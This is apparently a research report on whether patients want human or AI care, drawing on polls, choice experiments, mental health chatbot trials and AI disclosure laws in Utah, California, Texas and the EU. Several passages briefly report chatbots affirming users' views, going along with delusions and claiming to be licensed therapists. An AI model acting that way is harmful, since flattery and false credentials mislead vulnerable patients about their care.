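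Very few polls measure whether people want a person instead of AI. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a poll of 1,000 adults in May 2026, most would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, deal with concerns about medication, or give emotional support. In the ARISE survey, 88.4% expected a health care provider to explain their care plan better than an AI chatbot could, the most lopsided result in any of these polls. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) found that most people who had recently used AI for health questions still preferred a provider for sensitive conversations.

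These results show a strong preference for people when seeing one requires no extra money or waiting. None of the three polls covered whether respondents would ask for a person if their clinic put them through to an AI system first, how long they would wait for one, or how much they would pay. Someone can believe that a nurse explains a care plan better than a chatbot and still choose the chatbot's explanation tonight over waiting until next Thursday for the nurse's.

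Current behavior suggests that many people would use AI for health care without a professional. In the Ohio State poll, 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, more than the 42% who were open to AI in their care. Pew found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots. Of those users, 55% use them to get health information quickly, 43% to get it at little or no cost, and 35% to get information they are uncomfortable talking about.

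A patient can consult a chatbot at home and object to a doctor's use of AI without being inconsistent. At home, patients decide when to use the system and whether to believe it, while in a clinic somebody else decides, often without asking them. Some of the discomfort in these polls may therefore be about control, and asking patients before using AI might satisfy those who object for that reason.

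### Experiments on clinicians and accuracy

In the best-known early experiment, from 2019, Longoni and colleagues told some students that a doctor would diagnose them and others that a computer would. According to Healthcare Dive, 40% of the first group went ahead with the diagnosis, compared with 26% of the second. The result became a standard example of resistance to medical AI, but it dates from years before the public had used AI chatbots.

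A much larger recent experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much a clinician's presence matters to patients compared with other features of a visit. The researchers asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person then chose one visit from each of six pairs. The researchers varied six features of the visits at random, so a feature's effect is the average difference it makes to how often people choose a visit that has it.

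| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
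| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Accuracy has a larger total effect in the table than a clinician's presence, but most of that effect comes from bringing the AI up to the standard of a general practitioner. Compared with an AI at that standard, one as good as a specialist adds 5.7 points and one better than a specialist adds 13.4, which is less than the 18.4 points for a clinician's presence. If the effects simply add up, people would on average prefer a clinician with an AI as good as a general practitioner to a better-than-specialist AI on its own. But they would prefer the better-than-specialist AI on its own to a clinician with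 an AI that is worse than a general practitioner.

The experiment did not test whether the effects add up. People might care much less about having a clinician once they know the AI outperforms specialists, and averages can't show this. It also mattered that the complaint was a rash. For a suspected cancer, people might care more about having a clinician present, or more about accuracy.

The bigger limitation for judging a right to a human alternative is that every visit used AI. The clinician oversaw the system, and nobody could choose a clinician who worked without it. All the visits also cost the same. The 18.4 points therefore measure how much people value human oversight at no extra cost, and demand for a human alternative could be higher or lower.

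Performance also tended to matter most in other choice experiments. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 such studies, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. Researchers often included the way a system presents its results, but it was the least important feature in nine. However, only five of the studies surveyed patients. Sixteen surveyed the general public, and seven surveyed health professionals, whose preferences are weak evidence of what patients would choose.

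### When patients can choose a person

Some studies let patients choose a person, with or without AI. In *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, patients strongly preferred remote services led entirely by physicians, or hybrids of AI and a physician, to fully automated ones. Tuberculosis treatment lasts for months, which may make having a person involved more valuable to these patients than it would be in a single visit about a rash.

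*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, a study of consent before surgery, offered participants a choice between AI with much better information but no contact with a physician, and a physician with worse information. It reports that they preferred the physician both before and after their consultations, whether or not the consultation had involved ChatGPT. But the labels for the two options are swapped between the printed question and the results, so the finding needs to be repeated before it carries much weight. The question also did not say how much worse the physician's information was. Most people would accept a slightly incomplete explanation from a doctor, but far fewer would accept one that left out a serious risk of the operation.

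Most cancer patients seem to prefer a physician who uses AI to a physician or AI alone, according to the nine studies reviewed in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*. In one study, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening, so at most 33 wanted a physician working without AI. In six of the studies, some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* reports similar views from interviews with ten patients in Denmark, who were willing to share their health data with AI that supported their general practitioners but did not replace them.

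The weak right, to refuse care from AI alone, matches what most patients in these studies want, which is a physician in charge who may use whatever tools help. The strong right, to avoid AI altogether, would serve a minority, but rights often protect minorities, so that is not an argument against it. A hospital that offers the weak right should expect many patients to use it, though it can meet their requests with clinicians who use AI. It would receive fewer requests under the strong right, but each would be harder to meet.

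Demand also depends on what clinicians recommend. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* cites an earlier experiment by Robertson and colleagues, in which people were substantially more likely to choose AI when its accuracy had been demonstrated or when a primary care clinician nudged them towards it. A clinician's nudge could also discourage patients from asking for a person. A clinic that wanted few opt-outs could offer a human alternative, have its staff recommend the AI warmly, and then present the low number of opt-outs as evidence that few patients wanted a person.

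### What hypothetical choices leave out

People answering a survey don't have the rash they are asked to imagine, and a bad choice has no consequences for them. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments correctly predict more than 93% of real choices, which supports the method in general. That evidence is less reassuring here, because accurate predictions depend on people understanding their options. According to ARISE, only about a third of Americans have used AI for health care, and few have ever had an AI system in place of a clinician. Their choices could shift in either direction once they have.

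Experiments also give people information that patients lack. A respondent reads that the AI is "better than a specialist" and has no reason to doubt it. A real patient usually doesn't know how accurate the system or the available doctor is, and may not believe the hospital's figures. When patients can't judge accuracy, they may rely more on whether a clinician is there, so these experiments could understate demand for a human clinician.

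Waiting time probably has the opposite effect, making people less likely to choose a clinician. The rash experiment did not mention a wait and held the price constant, but a longer wait is the most likely drawback of asking for a person. In the consent study, too, the physician's patients gave up only the quality of the information. Many Americans already use chatbots because they are fast and inexpensive, which suggests that people who would choose a clinician over an AI system on equal terms may change their minds when the clinician is three weeks away. Clinics that offer both could find out by recording who asks for a person, how long they are told to wait, and who gives up before reaching one.

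## Preferences for people or machines in mental health care

In psychotherapy, the relationship with the therapist is part of the treatment, whereas a rash needs the same cream whether a doctor or an AI system diagnoses it. Psychologists call this relationship the therapeutic alliance, which includes the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to improve more. Someone who asks for a human therapist may therefore be asking for a different treatment, unless people can form the same sort of alliance with software.

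Other features of mental health care make people more likely to choose a machine. People who feel ashamed can find a machine easier to talk to, and many users have no therapist available. *Mind Companion* (2026) cites a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and waits that often exceed two months even in Europe. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) cites figures for England showing that patients of community mental health services in late 2023 waited a median of 45 days between referral and their second contact, and about a tenth waited more than 251 days.

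### Who would accept an AI therapist

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports on two surveys from spring 2026, each of about 1,100 adults. Asked to imagine seeking therapy and working with an AI therapist instead of having an in-person visit, 66% said they would be uncomfortable, including 49% who would be very uncomfortable, and 23% said they would be comfortable. Unlike most polls on medical AI, this one presented the AI as an alternative to a person.

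Among adults under 30, 37% would be comfortable with an AI therapist, compared with 20% of older adults. The figure for under-30s was 23% in August 2025, although age groups in a poll this small have wide margins of error. The share of under-30s who are very concerned that AI will make mental health problems worse also rose, from 29% in June 2025 to 45%.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey from June 2026, in which 36% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression. Another 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Opinion was more evenly divided on using chatbots for stress, with 29% saying they hurt more and 22% saying they help more.

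In Britain, the *Public Perceptions Survey* by BACP, an association of therapists, found that 18% of people would be comfortable talking to a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 60% for a therapist. BACP's members stand to benefit from that result, but it also means that up to 40% of people would not be comfortable talking to a therapist.

Some people may be reluctant to admit that they would use an AI therapist. In Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively* (2026), 35% of adults had a negative view of people who use AI as a therapist or mentor, and 10% had a positive one.

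People in distress use AI more for mental health support. For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from an online panel in October 2025. Respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for this purpose in a typical week, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. Respondents with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use it at all, but they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, such as daily users.

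People can use AI heavily without preferring it to a professional. Ueda and colleagues also asked people to rate professional help and AI help on pairs of adjectives such as "useless" and "useful". On a seven-point scale, professional help scored 1.7 points higher than AI help when respondents imagined a general mental health concern, and 2.0 points higher when they imagined having suicidal thoughts. Respondents who had experienced suicidal thoughts also rated professionals higher.

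Only heavy users who imagined a general concern rated professionals and AI about equally, and there were just 56 of them. They rated professionals no lower than other people did, but they rated AI much higher. It therefore seems unlikely that heavy users turn to AI because they dislike therapists.

### Looking things up and talking things through

Many people who use AI "for mental health" are looking something up, as they might in a search engine, so the number of users is a poor guide to demand for AI therapy. KFF (2026), an American health policy organization, found that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Eleven percent had looked up symptoms or conditions, 11% had wanted advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion.

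Estimates of AI use rise as the survey questions get broader. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covered use for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The highest figure comes from a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, described in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they used AI for | Share |
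| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | US adults | Therapy, ever | 6% |
| KFF | US adults | Talking through mental health concerns, past year | 9% |
| KFF | US adults | Any mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help with low mood, anger, nerves or stress | 19% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Online panel aged 18 to 49 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns, typical week | 35% |
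| Open Minds | US adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |

The samples also differ, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. The last figure is a poor measure of the market for AI therapy, since it differs by a factor of nine from the number of people who say they have tried it.

West Health found that 24% of people who had used AI for a health question in the previous 30 days had asked about mental health or emotional concerns, and 58% had asked about physical symptoms. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who asked AI about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who asked about their physical health followed up with a doctor. Some of the people who did not follow up presumably did not need treatment.

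### Telling a machine what is hard to tell a person

Some people ask a machine because they don't want to ask a person. In Pew's survey, 18% of all US adults were chatbot users who seek health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In West Health's survey, 18% of recent users said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. These figures cover all health topics, and embarrassment may well be more common for mental health.

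The clearest evidence on mental health comes from an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49% for health care professionals and 37% for psychologists. The shares were higher for friends (68%) and parents (61%).

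Cost and waiting lists don't fully explain why people turn to AI for support. In the Maxwell School's *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who led the American survey of 18-to-49-year-olds, notes that the country's 988 crisis line is free, open all night and available by text. Many young adults still seem more comfortable talking to AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone who is lonely or stressed may think a crisis line is meant for people in greater danger. Still, it suggests that more human services would not win over everyone who now confides in a chatbot.

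Talking to a machine is not necessarily private, and people may worry about what the company does with the conversation even if they fear a chatbot's judgment less than a therapist's. KFF found that 77% of adults are concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. Of the people in Pew's survey who use chatbots for health, only 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

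RAND reports that most young people who use chatbots for mental health advice have told no one about it, so the parents and teachers who could suggest talking to a person may not know there is a problem.

### People without a therapist

Many people who used AI for mental health advice had no therapist to choose instead. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for this purpose, compared with 14% of insured adults. Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) were more likely to have used it than White adults (12%). Use was also higher among adults under 30 (28%) than among those over 50 (8%). These groups overlap because younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured.

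Among under-30s who had used AI for any health question, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of adults in Britain had used a chatbot to support their mental health, for reasons that included easy access and long waits.

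Yet in the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people who had seen a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI for support as people who had not. Of the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they went less often since starting to use AI, and 14% said they went more often. But among those currently in treatment, 26% said they went more often and 16% less often.

About half of the heavy users said they went to therapy less often. AI may be replacing therapists, or people may be turning to AI after therapy ends for some other reason, such as money. A single survey that relies on memory can't distinguish the two. The difference matters for a right to a human alternative because people who lost their therapist would use the right if it guaranteed them an appointment, while people who left by choice might not.

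### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a machine can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College has been developing since 2019. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

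The Therabot group improved significantly more than the waiting-list group in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety, and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages measure change from before treatment, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway.

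Some 95% of the group used Therabot, for about six hours on average, and reported a therapeutic alliance comparable to that in ordinary outpatient therapy. Use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend, and thinks they felt comfortable because it would not judge them.

However, Jacobson personally monitored every message in the trial, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate chatbot responses, such as medical advice. Together, that is about one intervention for every four participants, though some people may have needed several. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with close human oversight, which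 few people have when they confide in a chatbot at home.

Michael Heinz, who ran the trial with Jacobson, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Jacobson still says, in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), that nothing replaces in-person care, but that there are far too few providers.

### What a waiting list can and can't show

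Comparing a treatment with a waiting list helps researchers account for improvement that would have happened anyway, since many depressed people get better without treatment and some join a trial when they are at their worst. But people on a waiting list get no attention, no daily reminder to reflect on their mood, and no reason to expect improvement soon, so a treatment can outperform a waiting list by providing only these things.

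A waiting list is still a fair comparison for people with no prospect of seeing a therapist, because their alternative to the chatbot is no treatment. A clinic considering replacing its therapists with AI needs to know whether patients would do as well. Dartmouth's claim that Therabot's results match those of the best outpatient therapy relies on other trials with other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison between Therabot and the same amount of in-person therapy.

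Chatbots have looked less impressive when compared with other tools. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. They found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety, though the trial was small. The British company Limbic tested its own app against digital workbooks for six weeks. According to *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, people engaged more with the app but did not get better results.

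### AI feedback against human feedback

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that comes closer to the comparison a clinic would need. The trial enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face feared situations. Participants did written exercises and normally got feedback on them about once a week.

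Two groups got feedback from a human and two got it from an AI system. For each source, the researchers told one group the truth about where the feedback came from and misled the other. A fifth group did the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list. Social anxiety started at about 40 in every group, on a scale from 0 to 68.

| Group | Average score after nine weeks |
| --- | --- |
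| Human feedback | 24.2 |
| AI feedback | 28.2 |
| Course without feedback | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 40.0 |

These averages cover only the people who answered the final questionnaire. Using everyone's weekly scores, the researchers estimated that AI feedback left people 1.15 points worse off than human feedback, a very small gap. They had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 3.32 points. But the plausible range ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse, which exceeds that limit, so the trial did not establish that AI feedback was good enough.

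The study stopped early, well short of the 480 people planned, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups supplied final scores. Drop-out was equal, with 48 of 88 people remaining in each of the human and AI groups, so there is no sign that AI feedback made people more likely to leave.

The group without feedback is a problem for both sides because its members did about as well as everyone else on the course, though only 20 of 44 gave final scores. If feedback adds little to the course, AI and human feedback would produce similar results however good or bad the AI was. The comparison also provides little evidence about talking therapy, because the human feedback consisted of weekly written comments, mostly by psychology students in their last semester. A licensed psychologist also checked every AI message before it was sent, but never changed one.

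The trial is more informative about preferences. Beforehand, 49% of participants preferred human feedback, 37% had no preference and 13% preferred AI. Neither the actual source of the feedback nor the source participants were told detectably affected their symptoms or the alliance. When the researchers offered to reveal who had written the feedback, only about 20% wanted to know. However, many participants doubted what they were told, which weakens the test of whether their beliefs about the source mattered.

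Other studies compare skill rather than recovery. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that Limbic's AI scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of CBT competence. According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, 227 adults in that study each had one text session with one of two AI systems or one of six therapists. In *Mind Companion*, 11 psychotherapists rated an AI model's replies above those of human therapists.

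These results make it hard to argue that machines cannot do the technical part of therapy. But a therapist working by text loses voice and facial expression, and a single good session doesn't show whether a patient will be better in six months. An Aarhus University study, covered in PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, found that chatbots could run a basic CBT session but adapted poorly to the individual.

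There is little evidence on whether chatbots provide lasting benefit. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months, but the review predates current models. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 users of a newer chatbot for up to a year but had no comparison group.

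Drop-out can also make a chatbot look more effective than it is. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, 18% had left by the one-month follow-up. More of them came from the chatbot group, and they had started with worse depression and anxiety than the people who stayed. Nobody asked them why they left, but some may have needed a person.

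### A chatbot at the entrance to human therapy

In England, chatbots have helped people reach human care. The NHS offers free talking therapies for depression and anxiety, and people can refer themselves without seeing a general practitioner first. Some services let them use a chatbot to do this. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* summarizes a study of the effect by Habicht and colleagues, who found that referrals rose overall, and particularly among minority groups such as bisexual and non-binary people. People from gender minorities especially valued having no human involved at that stage, because they could ask for help without fear of judgment or discrimination.

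Part of the attraction may be avoiding the GP. *Improving access to psychological therapy* describes an early service in Newham, east London, that took self-referrals long before these chatbots existed. Black patients made up 22% of self-referrals and 16% of GP referrals. Social phobia was the diagnosis in 13% of self-referrals but only 3% of GP referrals, perhaps because these patients feared seeing a GP.

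A referral does not guarantee treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that in four south London boroughs, most ethnic minority groups were less likely than White British people to be assessed after referral. Those who were assessed were also less likely to go on to a treatment session. If services add a chatbot but no therapists, the extra referrals it brings may only lengthen the wait.

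These patients wanted to first disclose their problems to a machine and accepted a human service for treatment. Requiring everyone to speak to a person first would have put some of them off, as would banning AI from referral as well as therapy. A human alternative suits them best if they can ask for it at any stage, including after they have told the machine what is wrong.

### Who would ask for a person, and who would not

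If a therapist were available as soon as AI and at the same price, most adults would probably choose the therapist, and older adults more often than younger ones. This preference seems weaker among people starting online treatment, since half of the participants in a Swedish trial had no preference or preferred AI. People who fear judgment or discrimination, or have felt dismissed by a clinician, are the most likely to avoid a person. But fear of judgment doesn't always lead people to prefer AI. Everyone in the Swedish trial had marked social anxiety, and more than three times as many preferred human feedback as preferred AI.

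The evidence is weakest for people in crisis, who face the greatest risk. The Swedish researchers excluded anyone with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a recent attempt. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate illness and often leave out high-risk patients. In a survey, people with suicidal thoughts rated professionals above AI, but that doesn't establish whom they would contact in the middle of the night or whether they would accept a chatbot's offer to transfer them to a person.

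Children's preferences are nearly as uncertain. RAND's survey starts at age 12 and the European one at 11, but their headline figures combine children with young adults. The Therabot and Swedish trials enrolled only adults. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 91.7% of the young users in RAND's study found the advice helpful, but adds that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users say. A child may need a parent's help to get a therapist, which is a serious obstacle if the child is using the chatbot to hide the problem from their parents.

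There is hardly any evidence on whether people with psychosis prefer care from people or machines. Ueda and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but not psychosis. *Mind Companion* cites research in which language models responded inappropriately to delusions and mania, and chatbots' tendency to agree with users is especially dangerous for these patients. A person may prefer a chatbot to a psychiatrist because it supports their delusion, so even a good survey of what these patients want would not settle what care a clinic should offer them.

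## Telling patients that AI is involved

In Pew's June 2026 survey, Yam and colleagues found that 46% of US adults were unsure whether a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, so they didn't know whether they had ever had a reason to ask for a person instead. Another 37% believed no provider had used it, and 16% believed one had.

Many of the 37% are probably mistaken. Healthcare Dive's *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026) reports that 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. In an American Medical Association survey early this year, 72% of physicians used AI in their practice. Some of this use is for billing or paperwork, and a doctor who uses AI may not use it for every patient, so we can't tell from these figures how many people are wrong.

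People with a postgraduate degree were more likely than people with a high school diploma or less to say that a provider had used AI (25% versus 11%), but they were just as likely to be unsure. Of the people who knew about AI in their care, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

In the same survey, 72% of respondents thought it very or extremely important that providers tell them about AI in their care, and 7% thought it unimportant. Whether a provider has to disclose this to a patient depends on where the patient lives and what the AI does.

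### Utah's chatbot notices

Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2025), requires companies that supply mental health chatbots to make sure the chatbot clearly discloses that it is AI and not a human before anyone can use its features. The chatbot must repeat the disclosure whenever a user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days. The notice rule, in the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), has no recorded amendments.

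Someone who opens the app every day may therefore see the notice only once. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts were more likely than others to use AI heavily for mental health, so some of the people at greatest risk may get the fewest reminders. A reminder could help a user who has started to treat the chatbot as a friend, though it would do little for one who has always known that it is software.

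Utah's HB 452 covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. It is unclear whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT meets that test. The law exempts software that only plays scripted exercises, and software that only analyzes what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. So a referral chatbot like those some English talking therapy services use might be exempt in Utah, even though people tell it about their symptoms.

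HB 452 also gives suppliers a defense against some accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how the supplier ensures that users understand they are interacting with AI, which is more demanding than displaying a notice. It must also cover testing, privacy and the response to an acute risk of physical harm, but it does not have to give users a way to reach a therapist.

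A second Utah law, SB 226, covers a wider range of businesses but applies in fewer situations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, Utah had required people in licensed occupations, such as nurses and psychologists, to disclose when a client was dealing with generative AI. SB 226 narrowed this rule in 2025, so disclosure is required only if the consumer asks or the interaction is "high-risk", such as when the AI collects sensitive personal information and contributes to significant medical or mental health decisions. A business that clearly discloses its AI at the start of an interaction, or throughout it, has a safe harbor.

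Under SB 226, a clinic's AI assistant that takes a patient's history and suggests a treatment would have to disclose that it is AI, while one that gives out opening hours would have to disclose this only when asked. These duties expire in July 2027 unless the legislature extends them again.

### California's label and what it leaves out

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each of these communications must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call.

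AB 3030 requires instructions for contacting a human, which neither Utah law does, and California's newer chatbot laws deal with access to outside help only in a crisis. But the instructions can direct the patient to a health care provider, an employee or an "other appropriate person", so the person who answers could be a receptionist rather than a clinician. AB 3030 also sets no deadline for a reply and does not require whoever answers to take over the care, so a patient who reaches a human may still not get care from one.

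The law also leaves out much of what people in Pew's survey wanted to know.

| Use of AI | Adults who want to be told | Does AB 3030 require notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyzing medical scans | 81% | Only if generative AI also communicates the result to the patient |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | Only if generative AI also communicates the diagnosis to the patient |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | Yes, if generative AI produces the explanation |
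| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | No |
| Ordering refills from a pharmacy | 64% | No |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | No |

Even where AB 3030 does apply, the duty disappears if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication.

### One message sent two ways

Suppose a woman's blood test shows slightly too much potassium. A language model drafts a message telling her to stop taking her potassium supplement and repeat the test in a week. The draft doesn't mention her blood pressure drug, which also raises potassium.

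If the clinic sends the draft automatically, it must put a disclaimer at the top and include instructions for contacting a person. The woman might call, mention her other medicine and get better advice. But she has no way of knowing what the AI missed, so she might just follow the advice in the message and never call.

If a nurse reads the draft first, the clinic can send it without a disclaimer or instructions. A careful nurse will notice the blood pressure drug and correct the advice, which protects the woman better than any disclaimer. But if the nurse approves the draft after a glance, the woman gets the same incomplete advice and doesn't learn that AI wrote it. She can still reply, but AI may draft the answer to that too.

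AB 3030's exemption gives clinics a good reason to have a clinician read what the AI writes. But it also encourages quick reviews, because the law does not define a review or set a minimum time for one. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor or have any particular expertise in the problem. Clinics mostly use AI drafts to save clinicians' time, so a clinic that dislikes the label will be tempted to keep the review as short as possible. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, also makes reviewers less likely to check the drafts carefully.

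California could keep the exemption for the disclaimer and still require the instructions, because a patient may want to talk to someone about her potassium even if a nurse has read the message. Clinics would have to add a line of text and spend time answering the calls.

### Companion chatbots, false credentials and Texas

California passed two more laws in 2025, both in force since January 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. SB 243 also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

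AB 489 prohibits developers and deployers from using titles, letters such as "MD," or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing the care, but it does not require them to tell patients that AI is involved. The law addresses the harm that EPIC described, in which a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist. A chatbot that never mentions credentials would still comply, even if its users assumed that a doctor was typing.

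Texas requires more disclosure than California for AI tools that only clinicians see. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients. They must also review the records that the AI creates. Even after this review they must disclose the AI's use, whereas in California a review removes the need for a notice.

A broader Texas law on AI governance, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI used in a service or treatment no later than the day they first provide it. In an emergency, they must do so as soon as they reasonably can. Neither Texas law requires providers to tell patients how to reach a person who could do the work instead.

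### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act contains two notification duties that matter to patients, but only one is in force. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A hospital can have this duty too, because the definition of a developer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes any organization that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name.

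In July, the European Commission gave examples of systems that are obviously AI, including tools meant only for trained health professionals, such as software that supports diagnoses and suggests treatments (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*). The professional knows that the tool is AI, but the patient never interacts with it, so Article 50(1) does not require anyone to tell her that AI influenced her diagnosis.

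Article 26(11) does not fully fill this gap. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* mentions a duty on deployers to inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. But the text of the law, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, restricts the duty to high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices count as high-risk through the product safety laws in Annex I instead. A hospital that uses AI to read mammograms is therefore using a high-risk system, but Article 26(11) does not require it to tell the patients.

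Even emergency triage may fall partly outside the duty to inform patients under Article 26(11) of the AI Act. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, Eglovitch (2026) reports on a draft under which triage systems that are medical devices would be high-risk through Annex I if they meet certain conditions. The draft leaves some doubt about whether hospitals using these systems would still have to inform patients.

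Article 26(11) was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it until December 2, 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on July 27, 2026. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

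*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the omnibus did not delay Article 50(1). The omnibus did give developers of existing systems until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images and sound. Those marks help software detect AI content, but a patient reading a message would not see them.

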